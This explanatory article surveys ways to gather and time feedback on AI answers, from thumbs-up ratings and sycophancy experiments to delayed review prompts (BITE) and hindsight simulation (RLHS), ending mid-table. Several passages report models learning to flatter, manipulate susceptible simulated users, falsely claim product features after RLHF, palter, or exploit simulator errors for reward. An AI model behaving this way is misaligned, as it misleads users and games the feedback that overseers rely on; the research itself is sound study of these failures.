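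| Test | Before training | After curated conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are modest. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. When the researchers trained that model to imitate the old answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying them. The tests show that replies can make a model better at standard tasks, but not whether the people who wrote the replies would approve of the new answers a month later.

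The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one. This would help a user who has changed her mind, but the model would adapt just as readily to a passing mood. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

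A change of subject has little effect on the scores. When a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 was, the scores for the email stayed near zero. In some such cases they were slightly positive, so the method occasionally counts moving on as mild approval. If the café user goes straight from the warm answer to asking about paint colours, she might slightly reinforce the warm answer, whatever she thought of it.

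### What users know that models miss

Feedback would be less useful if models could find the same faults without it. To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, maths and logic, and made four faulty versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version. In one of the 2,000 faulty answers, a database command that should have deleted inactive accounts deleted every account. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's message explaining the fix and once without. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 real exchanges in which users had complained.

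Feedback raised the share of planted errors that the larger of two models fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the smaller model's share from 42.7% to 77.9%. In the real exchanges, it raised the larger model's rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. Even telling the models only that the answer was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, raised the larger model's rate on a subset of planted errors by 3.4 percentage points and the smaller model's by about 10.

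Developers may overlook this benefit because they often use another language model to compare answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases in which a revision made with feedback fixed the fault and one made without it did not, and had a stronger model compare the two. For real exchanges, it chose the fixed answer 34% of the time when the larger model had written the revisions and 54% when the smaller one had. It tended to favour changes in style over substance. The researchers infer that users may supply information that the models lack. If so, a model could not acquire that information by training on its own output.

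The evidence is firmer for planted errors than for real complaints. A language model also judged whether each fault had been fixed, and its agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real exchanges. The general point is still plausible, because no model can work out the café user's actual rent from a plan that states it wrongly, but she could supply it in one sentence if she has read the lease.

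### Silence, politeness and hidden outcomes

Disappointed users often don't complain. Kongsilp studied what happens when a system treats their politeness as approval. A small language model attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated shop. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a separate classifier had accepted based only on the customer's request and reaction. Kongsilp wrote the simulated customers to behave like people, so they might complain, answer vaguely, move on without comment or politely give up.

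In three of five runs, the classifier classified one to three polite goodbyes as signs of success on the first night. One customer had asked for loafers and received nothing, but thanked the assistant warmly for trying. After one night of training on such failures, all three shopping assistants had almost stopped buying anything. They ended at 3 or below on a test scored out of 100, while assistants trained on true outcomes averaged 62.

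Kongsilp then built a classifier that first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If the customer is silent, moves on or says "I guess that'll do", the system learns nothing from the attempt. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints mistaken for success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of genuine acceptances recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%. For two weeks, four of five assistants trained this way did nearly as well as those trained on true outcomes, then declined for reasons Kongsilp could not establish. They had only about two usable reactions a day to learn from.

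A larger classifier might not do better. Kongsilp had a 32-billion-parameter model, more than 50 times the classifier's size, write replies that were either politely unhappy or sarcastic and then label them. It labelled about half of each kind as approval.

A classifier can also read users' reactions correctly and still miss failures that the users cannot see. In a second setting, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders but could not see the database where it was supposed to make the changes. They thanked it sincerely, and the classifier correctly recorded that they were satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The café user was in the same position when she clicked thumbs-up. Her thanks were genuine, and interpreting them more skillfully would not have revealed the rent.

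All of Kongsilp's customers were simulated and the models were very small, so the percentages may not carry over to real assistants. Kongsilp also designed the stricter classifier after seeing the earlier one fail with the same simulated customers. But the problem of the hidden database doesn't depend on those details, because a customer can't react to something she doesn't know. It is safest to treat silence as a missing answer rather than a weak yes.

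### Experiments on flattery

Advice about one's own life is hard to check on the spot, and flattery can make it harder. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how often 11 language models side with the user. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

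In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI answer that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with an assistant that had been told to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering version rated their own behaviour as 25% more right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

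A developer would have counted the higher ratings and planned return visits as success. Written comments wouldn't have exposed the problem, because participants described the flattering assistant as objective or fair about as often as they did the one told to find fault. However, some of the difference in ratings and planned return visits may come from people's dislike of an assistant that was always against them.

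Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, dealt with this by adding a neutral assistant that gave several perspectives and took no side. In one of their five studies, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

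Their reasons are more informative than the vote. People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but the share who cited "most useful advice" did not differ significantly between those who chose each assistant. Citing advice as a reason for a choice is not the same as rating it, since people can want to continue a conversation without thinking its advice was the best. Another of the studies asked 391 people for separate ratings, which distinguish judgments that a single thumbs-up would merge. They scored the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not significantly higher for practical information.

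The preference for sycophancy persisted with repeated use. In the longest study, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three assistants or to none, and those with an assistant discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do harm. Across the sessions, people with the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful than the other groups did and were more willing to act on its advice. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

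Three weeks of immediate ratings would therefore have favoured the sycophantic assistant, just as one day's ratings would have. The study doesn't show that participants would have rejected the assistant's advice on reflection, since its main outcomes did not include second ratings of earlier answers. Some might have stood by their ratings, because people can still value feeling understood after thinking it over.

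### What happened in deployed assistants

In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win the approval of simulated users, and found that the models could learn to manipulate them. Some models manipulated only the users who were easy to influence, which made the problem hard to detect in averages. Within months of this finding, a company had to withdraw an assistant for excessive flattery, and researchers later found a related pattern in the ratings of real users.

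OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 GPT-4o update, whose training had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a longer account, it added that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that testers were told to concentrate on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. It also says that OpenAI blamed overtraining on thumbs ratings, a firmer claim than the company's own early view that several changes had combined to cause the problem.

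*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases in which an assistant might undermine a person's own judgment. The researchers call this disempowerment, which includes distorting someone's beliefs about reality, values or actions. According to Anthropic's summary, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations had the potential for severe disempowerment, depending on the domain. Software development made up about 40% of use but carried little of the risk, which was concentrated in personal and emotional matters.

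The Decoder reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But when there were signs that users had acted on what Claude told them, they tended to rate the conversations poorly, according to *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a copy of Anthropic's summary. The exception was users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it, who still gave favourable ratings.

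This is the closest evidence from a deployed assistant that approval falls after people experience the results of its advice, but the study compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time. Users may also be more likely to mention what they did when they regret it, which would make ratings in that group look worse. The exception suggests that waiting may not always produce a more reliable rating. If the café user has come to believe that a quarter of sales is a normal rent, she may keep praising the answer for as long as she believes it.

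### Which questions still have to be asked

Existing signals are enough when the user could see the fault and had a reason to mention it. A programmer who pastes in an error message has shown that the code failed, and someone who asks for half the length has shown that the answer was too long for her. Asking either of them to rate the answer would add little. Developers can also use clusters of rephrased requests or thumbs-down ratings to decide which kinds of answer to examine first. But fewer complaints don't prove that a new version is better, because an assistant that flatters its users may also get fewer.

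These signals rarely show what a user would have thought of an answer she never saw. The café user received only the warm reply, so nothing in her chat shows whether she would have preferred less encouragement and a warning about rent. A developer also can't tell from her visits whether she depends on the assistant or benefits from it.

She thanked the assistant, clicked thumbs-up and came back the next evening to choose a name for the café, all of which would count in favour of the answer. The first sign against it came in the spring, when she asked about ending the lease. Even then, she might have blamed the landlord, the weather or herself. To find out whether she now thinks the assistant should have questioned her figures, the developer has to ask her.

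## Asking again later with delayed review prompts

A delayed review prompt is a short request to judge an AI answer again hours or days later. The café user might get one in April that shows her what the assistant told her in January and asks what it should have said. A prompt that comes before she has paid any rent can only collect her first opinion again. If it comes a year later, she may not remember the conversation.

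### Three ways to choose the moment

The simplest rule is to wait a fixed time before asking again. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a separation, with a follow-up after seven days. Right after the session, 61.7% of chatbot users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of a control group who had only filled in a survey. Among those who replied a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. A fixed week works here because everyone in the trial is living with a breakup throughout. It is too soon for the café user, who a week after her conversation is still signing a lease and hasn't opened for business.

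Online shops have run the largest experiments on how long to wait. In two of them, described in Stone's *Ask for Customer Reviews at the Right Time*, Miyeon Jung and colleagues randomly chose which of over 300,000 customers of South Korean marketplaces got a review reminder. Travel customers who got one received it 1, 5, 9 or 13 days after their trip. According to the team's article *When Is the Best Time to Ask Customers for a Review?*, next-day reminders made people less likely to post a review and 13-day reminders made them more likely. The researchers concluded that a reminder does harm when it arrives sooner than customers take, on average, to write a review. More than half of reviewers took over five days to post in an industry survey cited by the W. P. Carey School of Business in *Seeking reviews from online buyers?* (2023). However, reviews written sooner tend to contain more detail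 because the memory is fresh.

The timing of the reminder had almost no effect on the ratings. These customers had already taken their trips, and they learned little more about the hotel in a few extra days. A designer therefore shouldn't expect a delay to turn an immediate rating into a considered one unless something happens in the meantime that gives users more to judge by.

Sending prompts after a fixed delay takes few resources and doesn't require monitoring users. But many of the people prompted will have nothing new to report, and the prompts may arrive at a bad time. *ReflectEd* (Sakib, Tarin and colleagues, 2026) sent 20 students questions about a group project on alternate days for a week. Some said the most demanding questions felt heavy on busy days, and the researchers suggest adapting the timing to a person's workload and milestones.

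Another option is to ask at a random moment, as researchers often do in experience sampling, which sends people short questionnaires during daily life. Random timing shows what is typical. If the software draws old conversations at random, it will also pick up plans the user dropped, which prompts triggered by events would miss. But most conversations are about small matters. If one in fifty concerns a serious decision, the software will need to send about fifty prompts to reach one. The designer can reduce this number by drawing only from conversations about serious decisions.

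Random moments are also inconvenient. *Effect of experience sampling schedules on response rate and recall accuracy* compared three schedules with 20 people over three weeks, checking their answers about their phone use against the phones' records. Prompts sent when people unlocked their phones got more replies, and more accurate ones, than prompts sent at random or at set intervals. But it may be better not to ask immediately after an unlock. *Side effects of experience sampling protocols* (Reiter, Sakel and colleagues, 2025), a four-week experiment with 395 people, found that prompts tied only indirectly to an unlock got more replies than those sent directly after one, although people took longer to respond. What people reported about their own state did not depend on the schedule.

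Frequent prompts can change the people who receive them. *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, by Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, reports signs that repeated questionnaires altered people's responses, feelings and awareness of their emotions. A café user who had to review her chats every day might come to read them more critically than other users would, and her ratings would no longer represent theirs.

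The third option is to wait for an event suggesting that the user has acted on the answer, such as a booking, a purchase or a signed lease. This timing best suits a considered preference, because the user is likely to have learned something by then. However, software has to watch for the event, often in places where users keep private information. It also misses actions that leave no electronic trace and people who decided against acting. If an accountant had talked the café user out of signing the lease, the user would have a strong opinion of the assistant's advice but would never be asked for it. A developer who relied on events alone would hear mostly from people who did what the assistant suggested.

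### How BITE detects an action

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, an event-triggered Chrome extension that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It follows five steps.

1. When a user talks to one of these assistants, a language model sorts the conversation into one of nine topics, among them shopping, travel, homework, careers and relationships, or marks it "other". BITE follows up only the nine topics.
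2. The user rates the answer on six questions, each with a scale from 1 to 5. They cover how helpful, accurate, relevant, trustworthy, clear and harmful it was.
3. BITE then watches the user's Gmail account for an email on the same topic whose words overlap heavily with the earlier conversation. It treats such an email as a sign that she has probably acted on the answer.
4. It shows her the old conversation and asks her to rate the answer again.
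5. It asks whether she will share her browsing between the conversation and the email, limited to websites relevant to that event. Until then, the record of sites, page titles and times stays on her computer, and she can accept or refuse each time.

The measure of overlap in the third step is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

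J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

BITE asks for the second rating when J is above 0.5. Suppose the café user wrote to the assistant, "Should I sign the café lease", and later emailed the landlord, "I will sign the café lease Friday". Together, the two messages contain eight different words and share five of them (I, sign, the, café, lease), so J is 5/8, or 0.625, and BITE asks her for the second rating.

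Now suppose she writes, "I will not sign the café lease." She has turned the lease down, but this email also has seven different words and shares the same five, so it too scores 0.625. "Happy to take the shop from March" commits her as firmly as the first email did, but it scores only 1/12 because the one word it shares with her question is "the". Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. Length is also a problem, because J can't exceed the size of the smaller set of words divided by the size of the larger. If a conversation contains 300 different words and an email contains 60, the score can't rise above 0.2, even if every word in the email comes from the conversation. The software will therefore miss a short message that settles a long discussion if it compares the message with the whole discussion.

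The first step can also go wrong. The model that sorted the conversations chose the right topic for 77% of 200 test conversations. The café plan doesn't fit any of the nine topics well, so the model might put it under careers or, wrongly, under restaurants, which covers where to eat. If it chose "other", BITE would never ask her about the plan.

The consent step is the part of the design most worth copying, because BITE's users decide whether to share their browsing history after the event, when they know which days and sites are involved. If a company asks when they install a program, they have to approve disclosures that neither side can yet describe. Most participants were comfortable with this step, though three wanted finer control, such as choosing individual pages. The extension still needs broad permission at the start, because it has to read users' email to know when to ask.

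### What eight people changed their minds about

Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested BITE for two weeks with eight people aged 18 to 34, most of them students. Participants used assistants as they normally would, filled in a daily diary and earned between $40 and $100. The extension recorded 182 rated conversations. Participants rated 71 of the answers again, on average 44 hours after the first rating. The results cover all six questions except the one on helpfulness.

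| Question | How the second rating differed from the first | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 ratings rose, 32 fell | .045 |
| Clarity | None rose, 29 fell | .068 |
| Harmfulness | Every change was towards more harm | .083 |
| Accuracy | Many changes, in both directions | Not significant |
| Relevance | Changes in both directions | Not significant |

The p-value is the probability of a shift at least this large if ratings had no real tendency to move in one direction. Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on the five-point scale. The researchers define the change as the first rating minus the second, so their positive average means that the second ratings were lower. But one version of the paper describes this as a rise in trust, with 80% of the changes going up.

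This is weak statistical evidence. If the five tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of .05 would be about 23%. The researchers do not appear to have corrected for this. A standard correction would lower the threshold to .01, which the result for trust doesn't meet.

These tests rest on very little data, as the p-value for clarity shows. If the 71 pairs of ratings were independent, 29 falls and no rises would give a p-value of a few in a billion. The reported value is .068, which is what the usual approximation of this test gives for only four changes, all in the same direction. The researchers may therefore have averaged each person's ratings first and found that four of the eight people had changed their view of clarity. Averaging would be the right way to handle repeated ratings by the same people, but it leaves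 a sample of only eight. They also report a significant binomial test for trust, which treats each revision as independent even though the same eight people made all of them.

Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations, followed by shopping at 9.6%. Two days is long enough to find out that an explanation of a statistics problem was wrong, but much too short to learn whether a career move was wise. An email that resembles a conversation doesn't prove that the user acted, and the researchers did not measure how the task turned out. The study might have caused some of the fall in trust, since participants answered questions about AI every day. One participant said the study had made her more aware of her use of AI.

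The interviews explain more about why ratings change. An estate agent was certain about a policy because an assistant had described it to her. After people replied to her email about it, she checked another source and found that the policy had been repealed. A teaching assistant read several papers after discussing a project with an assistant and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. In both cases the person found new information between the two ratings. Another participant said, "It is not just time, it is what you do with the time". Her remark fits the results from the Korean marketplaces, where extra days alone barely changed the ratings.

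BITE shows that researchers can collect second ratings during ordinary use, and that some will differ from the first within two days. It can't establish how often or how far a typical user's ratings would fall. The researchers also say they cannot separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was.

### What distorts a later judgment

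By April the café owner knows more than she did in January, but she may be worse at recalling what she knew and felt then, which she needs to do to judge fairly what the assistant should have told her that evening. The psychologist Linda Levine studied this kind of memory among supporters of Ross Perot, who left the American presidential race in July 1992 and later re-entered it. The supporters described their feelings after he withdrew, then tried to recall those feelings after the election in November. Levine reported in 1997 that their memories were partly accurate but had shifted towards how they saw the event by then. Similarly, if the café owner is now anxious about money, she might recall having had doubts in January when she was in fact delighted.

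A delayed review prompt should show the user the original conversation instead of asking her to remember it. Her messages record how confident she was. BITE's participants found their browsing records useful as reminders of what they had read and which alternatives they had considered. For most answers, the conversation should be enough of a reminder, and showing it doesn't require the user to disclose anything new.

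Showing the café owner the conversation doesn't remove hindsight bias, because she will read it knowing what happened next. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated this bias in a 1975 study of predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the visits, students estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they tried to recall their estimates. If they believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. The café owner may now think that anyone could see the rent was too high, and conclude that the assistant was careless to miss it. She may be right, but she would probably be just as sure if the trouble had come from a burst pipe that nobody could have predicted.

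If the designer writes down what she expects beforehand, she can later check her memory against it. Her plan already records one expectation, that rent will be a tenth of her sales. For other decisions, the assistant could invite the user to add a line about what she expects and how sure she is. In a 1977 paper, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias shrank when people considered how they would have explained the opposite result. The café owner could spend a few seconds imagining that the street had turned out busy and the rent affordable, and then say whether the assistant's answer would still look careless to her.

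Outcome bias is a different error, in which a person judges a decision by how it turned out, even when she knows that nobody could have foreseen the result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 by describing a doctor who chose a heart operation for a patient, knowing that 8% of such patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that the patient died. The doctor had the same information in both versions, but participants rated his thinking as better when the patient lived. When asked, they agreed that the outcome should not affect their ratings.

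That last finding suggests that telling the café owner to ignore her luck isn't enough, so it is safer to ask her for one judgment before the outcome is known, for example once she has the real rent figures but hasn't opened. If the designer wants her judgment after a month of trading, comparing groups can help. The company could randomly give half of its users a warmer version of the assistant and the other half a more sober one. Rain will spoil about as many openings in each group, so on average it will lower both groups' ratings by similar amounts. If enough users reply, the difference between the average ratings then shows which version people prefer in hindsight. The designer shouldn't try to remove every effect of outcomes, because bad advice does cause some failures. A single closure is weak evidence about the advice the owner received, but if many more cafés close in one group than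 in the other, the advice is a likely cause.

People also defend their own choices. In an experiment published in 2007, Linda Henkel and Mara Mather had people choose between pairs of options and later try to remember each option's features. Before the memory test, the researchers falsely told some of them that they had picked the option they had rejected. Those people tended to remember good features as belonging to the option they believed they had chosen. The café owner signed her lease partly because of the assistant's warm answer, so she may remember that answer as more balanced than it was. But if the café is failing, the same wish to protect herself could lead her to blame the assistant rather than her own forecast.

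A question about the assistant's answer can give her less to defend than one about her decision. If the prompt is "What should the assistant have told you?", she can criticise the answer and still stand by her decision on the lease, which is harder if she has to say whether it was a mistake to follow the advice. The prompt also shouldn't display her original thumbs-up, since she might repeat it to look consistent. The software already has that rating and can compare it with her new answer without showing it to her.

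Of these problems, the effect of luck deserves the most attention for advice about large decisions, because results are very noticeable and people judge advice by them even when they think they shouldn't. Forgetting is the easiest to fix. None of these studies involved AI assistants, so a developer would have to measure each effect with real users, for example by showing the old conversation to a random half of them and comparing the two groups' ratings.

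### Asking before the answer

A designer can avoid all four distortions by asking the user what she wants before she gets an answer. At that point she has no result to judge by, no choice to defend, and no excitement from a warm reply.

People can make different choices in advance than they do on the spot. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose films to watch on different days, some serious, such as *Schindler's List*, and others lighter. One group chose all its films at once, and the other chose each film on the day. The paper describes a "vice" as an option with a small immediate reward and a large later drawback, and a "virtue" as the reverse. According to the encyclopedia entry *Diversification bias*, people who chose all their films at once picked more of the serious ones. Similarly, the café user might ask for tough criticism of next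 month's plan and encouragement about tonight's.

The advance choice may not be the considered one, because the experiment combines two possible causes, both named in the paper's subtitle. One is the pull of immediate pleasure, which is weaker when the film is for next week. The other is a habit of choosing variety when picking several things together, which could put a serious film on the list even for someone who feels no temptation. If variety is the reason, the person who chose *Schindler's List* in advance hasn't revealed a deeper preference for it. She may only have thought that three comedies were too many. A designer could separate the two causes by asking about a single future conversation instead of several at once.

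A more basic limit of asking beforehand is that the user can't take account of what she hasn't yet learned. In January the café user could say whether she wanted blunt or gentle advice, but not that the assistant should question her rent, because she thought the rent was fine. Advance questions therefore suit tone and the order of praise and criticism, which she can judge without further facts. To find out what the assistant left out, a designer needs to ask her later or give her an outcome to consider, which could be simulated.

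The two methods also work together. Before the user leaves the chat, the assistant can offer to show her the answer again on a date she chooses. If she picks one, the software doesn't need to read her email to guess when she has acted on the answer. The request will also surprise her less. This works only for people who accept the offer, and they may be more reflective than those who decline.

### A prompt for the café owner

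Suppose the café user asked about her plan on 14 January. The assistant answered and then offered to show her its answer again a month after she opened, and she agreed and gave 2 March as her opening date. In early April, after she has finished some other request, she sees this:

> On 14 January you asked whether your café plan was sound. Your question and the assistant's answer are below.
>
> Given what you knew that evening, and leaving aside how the café has done since, what should the assistant have told you?
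>
> - Much the same as it did
> - The same, with more encouragement
> - The same, with more questions about the plan
> - Something quite different
> - I don't know, or I'd rather not say
>
> Did the answer affect what you decided? Yes / A little / No
>
> We will receive only these two replies and the version of the assistant you used, unless you tick the box below.
>
> ☐ I also want to share the January conversation.

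The prompt leaves out rent because mentioning that she had expected it to take a tenth of her sales would suggest which fault to find. The second question asks her directly for information that BITE had to infer from an email. If she says the answer made no difference, the developer still learns what she thinks of it but has less reason to connect it with the lease. Asking her to leave aside how the café has done will reduce outcome bias only partly, if at all, so her reply is most useful for comparing randomly assigned versions.

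April is late for her, though, so a developer could ask once before she signs, perhaps three days after the conversation: "Have you been able to check the rent and sales figures in your plan? If so, does the January answer still look right to you?" This question does mention the figures, because it is meant to collect an informed preference, and she can answer it before luck has affected the outcome. It could also save her money, since checking might stop her from signing. But it changes what happens next, so in April she would be judging the assistant and the reminder together. To measure the answer alone, the developer would need a group of users who received no reminder, and it would be hard to justify withholding one from people about to sign a lease if the developer had good reason to think the advice was wrong.

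Some users who plan a café will never open it, and a prompt tied to the opening date would miss them. If a user hasn't confirmed by mid-April that she opened, the software can show her the same questions then. A user who dropped her plan after talking to her bank can say what the assistant should have told her just as well as one who opened her café.

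## Showing simulated outcomes instead of waiting

When the café owner answers a prompt in April, she has already been paying rent for weeks and the developer has waited almost three months. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which provides hindsight feedback without the wait. A language model simulates what would happen if a user acted on an answer, and an evaluator judges the answer after seeing that outcome. The developer doesn't have to contact the user later, and users don't have to act on bad advice for the evaluator to identify it.

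The method works in five steps.

1. A person, or a language model playing one, asks an assistant for advice.
2. After reading the answer, she decides what to do.
3. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, generates an outcome. Liang and colleagues use a language model for this.
4. An evaluator who has seen the conversation and the outcome judges the advice, for example by comparing it with another assistant's.
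5. The developer trains the assistant on these judgments.

Without the third step, this is ordinary RLHF. An earlier workshop version of *RLHS* argues that delaying people's feedback would also help, so simulation is a faster substitute for the delayed review prompts described above.

### Foresight and hindsight

Advice is usually worth something only once a person acts on it, so anyone who rates it immediately has to guess how things will turn out. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar habit in people who judge unfinished pieces of reasoning, since they often prefer one that they expect to end well. An assistant can raise its rating by making the guess more optimistic. Liang and colleagues express this with two formulas, given here in slightly simplified notation:

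Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as whether the café's street is busy, and *z* is the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is how well she can expect to do, by her own preferences, if the world is in state *s* and she acts as someone in state of mind *z* would. The formulas differ only in where the probabilities come from. The foresight value uses her own beliefs, *b*, which the assistant has just influenced. The hindsight value uses the world model, *P*, and the developer can leave the conversation out of the information the model receives, *w*.

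Suppose signing the lease is worth +10 to the café user if the street is busy and −10 if it is quiet, and not signing is worth 0. The true chance of a busy street is 20%, but the world model's estimate is 40%. The table compares three answers, using invented numbers.

| Answer | Her belief that the street is busy | Her decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80% | Signs | +6 | −2 |
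| Very warm | 99% | Signs | +9.8 | −2 |
| Sober | 30% | Doesn't sign | 0 | 0 |

A developer who trains on foresight rewards the very warm answer most. In hindsight the sober answer scores highest, because the extra warmth changes her beliefs but not the street. The world model's estimate of the chance of success is double the true chance, but it still ranks the answers correctly, as it would with any estimate below 50%. So an imperfect simulation can be good enough. Its errors don't depend on what the assistant wrote, so the assistant can't raise its score by making them larger.

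### Where the argument stops

If the world model put the chance of a busy street at 70%, signing would be worth +4 and the warm answer would score higher. An assistant trained this way would learn to get people to sign, and misleading them might be the easiest way to do it. Hindsight removes the reward for merely raising a user's hopes, but not the reward for steering her towards whichever decision the simulator scores higher. Even with a perfect simulator, the assistant could be rewarded for a lie that led to a good decision. An assistant that scared the café user off by inventing a rival next door would score as well as one that showed her the real rent.

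Training also tends to exploit the simulator's mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another that would do better in the real world. It proves that exploitation is "essentially unavoidable" when there are many possible ways of acting, as there are for an assistant that can write almost anything. Under a looser definition of exploitation, it derives a horizon within which planning is safe.

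That result is in tension with another of Liang and colleagues' proofs, which gives a reason to look further ahead. If each month's results count for a fraction γ of the previous month's, looking *N* months ahead leaves out at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in value between two answers. If γ is 0.9, looking one month ahead can miss up to 81% of that difference, a year up to 25% and three years about 2%. But the proof limits only what the simulation leaves out, not its errors, and a simulated third year of a café is likely to contain more errors than the first month.

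Keeping the conversation away from the world model may also be difficult. The café user's plan, which she described in the conversation, includes her mistaken assumption about rent. If a developer passes the whole plan to the world model, it may predict a healthy business because of that mistake. If the developer withholds the plan, the world model has no information about her café. The developer would have to extract the facts that matter and replace the doubtful ones with independent figures, such as actual rents on the street.

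The evaluator, unlike the simulator, reads the conversation, so an evaluator charmed by the assistant might see the café fail and blame the owner. The formulas also hold the user's preferences fixed, so they don't apply to an assistant that changes what she wants, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy videos.

### Scoring a purchase

To find out whether hindsight helps, Liang and colleagues needed a measure of how well advice turned out that didn't depend on anyone's rating. They built an imaginary shop with ten kinds of product. A customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features, and has one feature she must have. The assistant can see the full list of features and she can't. Her utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that lacks the required feature. If she buys a suitable item, it is

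utility = cheapest suitable price / price she paid

In one scenario, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Option A has it and costs $1,860, option C has it and costs $1,438, and option B costs $1,010 but its resolution isn't listed. Buying C scores 1. Buying A scores about 0.77 (1,438/1,860) because she pays more than she has to. If she buys B and it lacks 8K, she scores −1. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told her that B had 8K resolution, and she bought it, while one trained with hindsight recommended C.

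The researchers trained small Llama language models as assistants, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters served as the customer, the world model and the evaluator. In the main shopping experiment, an assistant trained on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71, worse than the 0 for customers who leave without buying anything. Hindsight training lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the much weaker assistant model also served as the world model, which supports the claim that a poor simulator can be good enough. However, the simulator in this experiment only had to determine whether a product had a feature.

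In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what immediate feedback had taught the assistants. In their scenarios, the cheapest product either lacked the feature the customer wanted or came with no information about it. Before RLHF, one assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where it was absent and 20.9% of those where it was unknown. After RLHF, it did so in 67.9% and 84.5%. Separate questions to the model suggested that it was not much more confused about the facts than before, but had mostly stopped reporting them accurately.

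They also studied paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. After RLHF, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.89 in the customer's utility, compared with 0.49 before. An evaluator who checks each sentence for accuracy could approve such an answer. One who sees the outcome has a better chance of catching the problem, because the customer still ends up with the wrong product.

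### What human shoppers thought

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants, one trained on immediate feedback and one trained with hindsight, on 200 people recruited online in the United States. They assigned 20 people to each of ten shopping scenarios, half to each assistant. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret. The session took about five minutes.

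| Measure | RLHF assistant | RLHS assistant |
|---|---|---|
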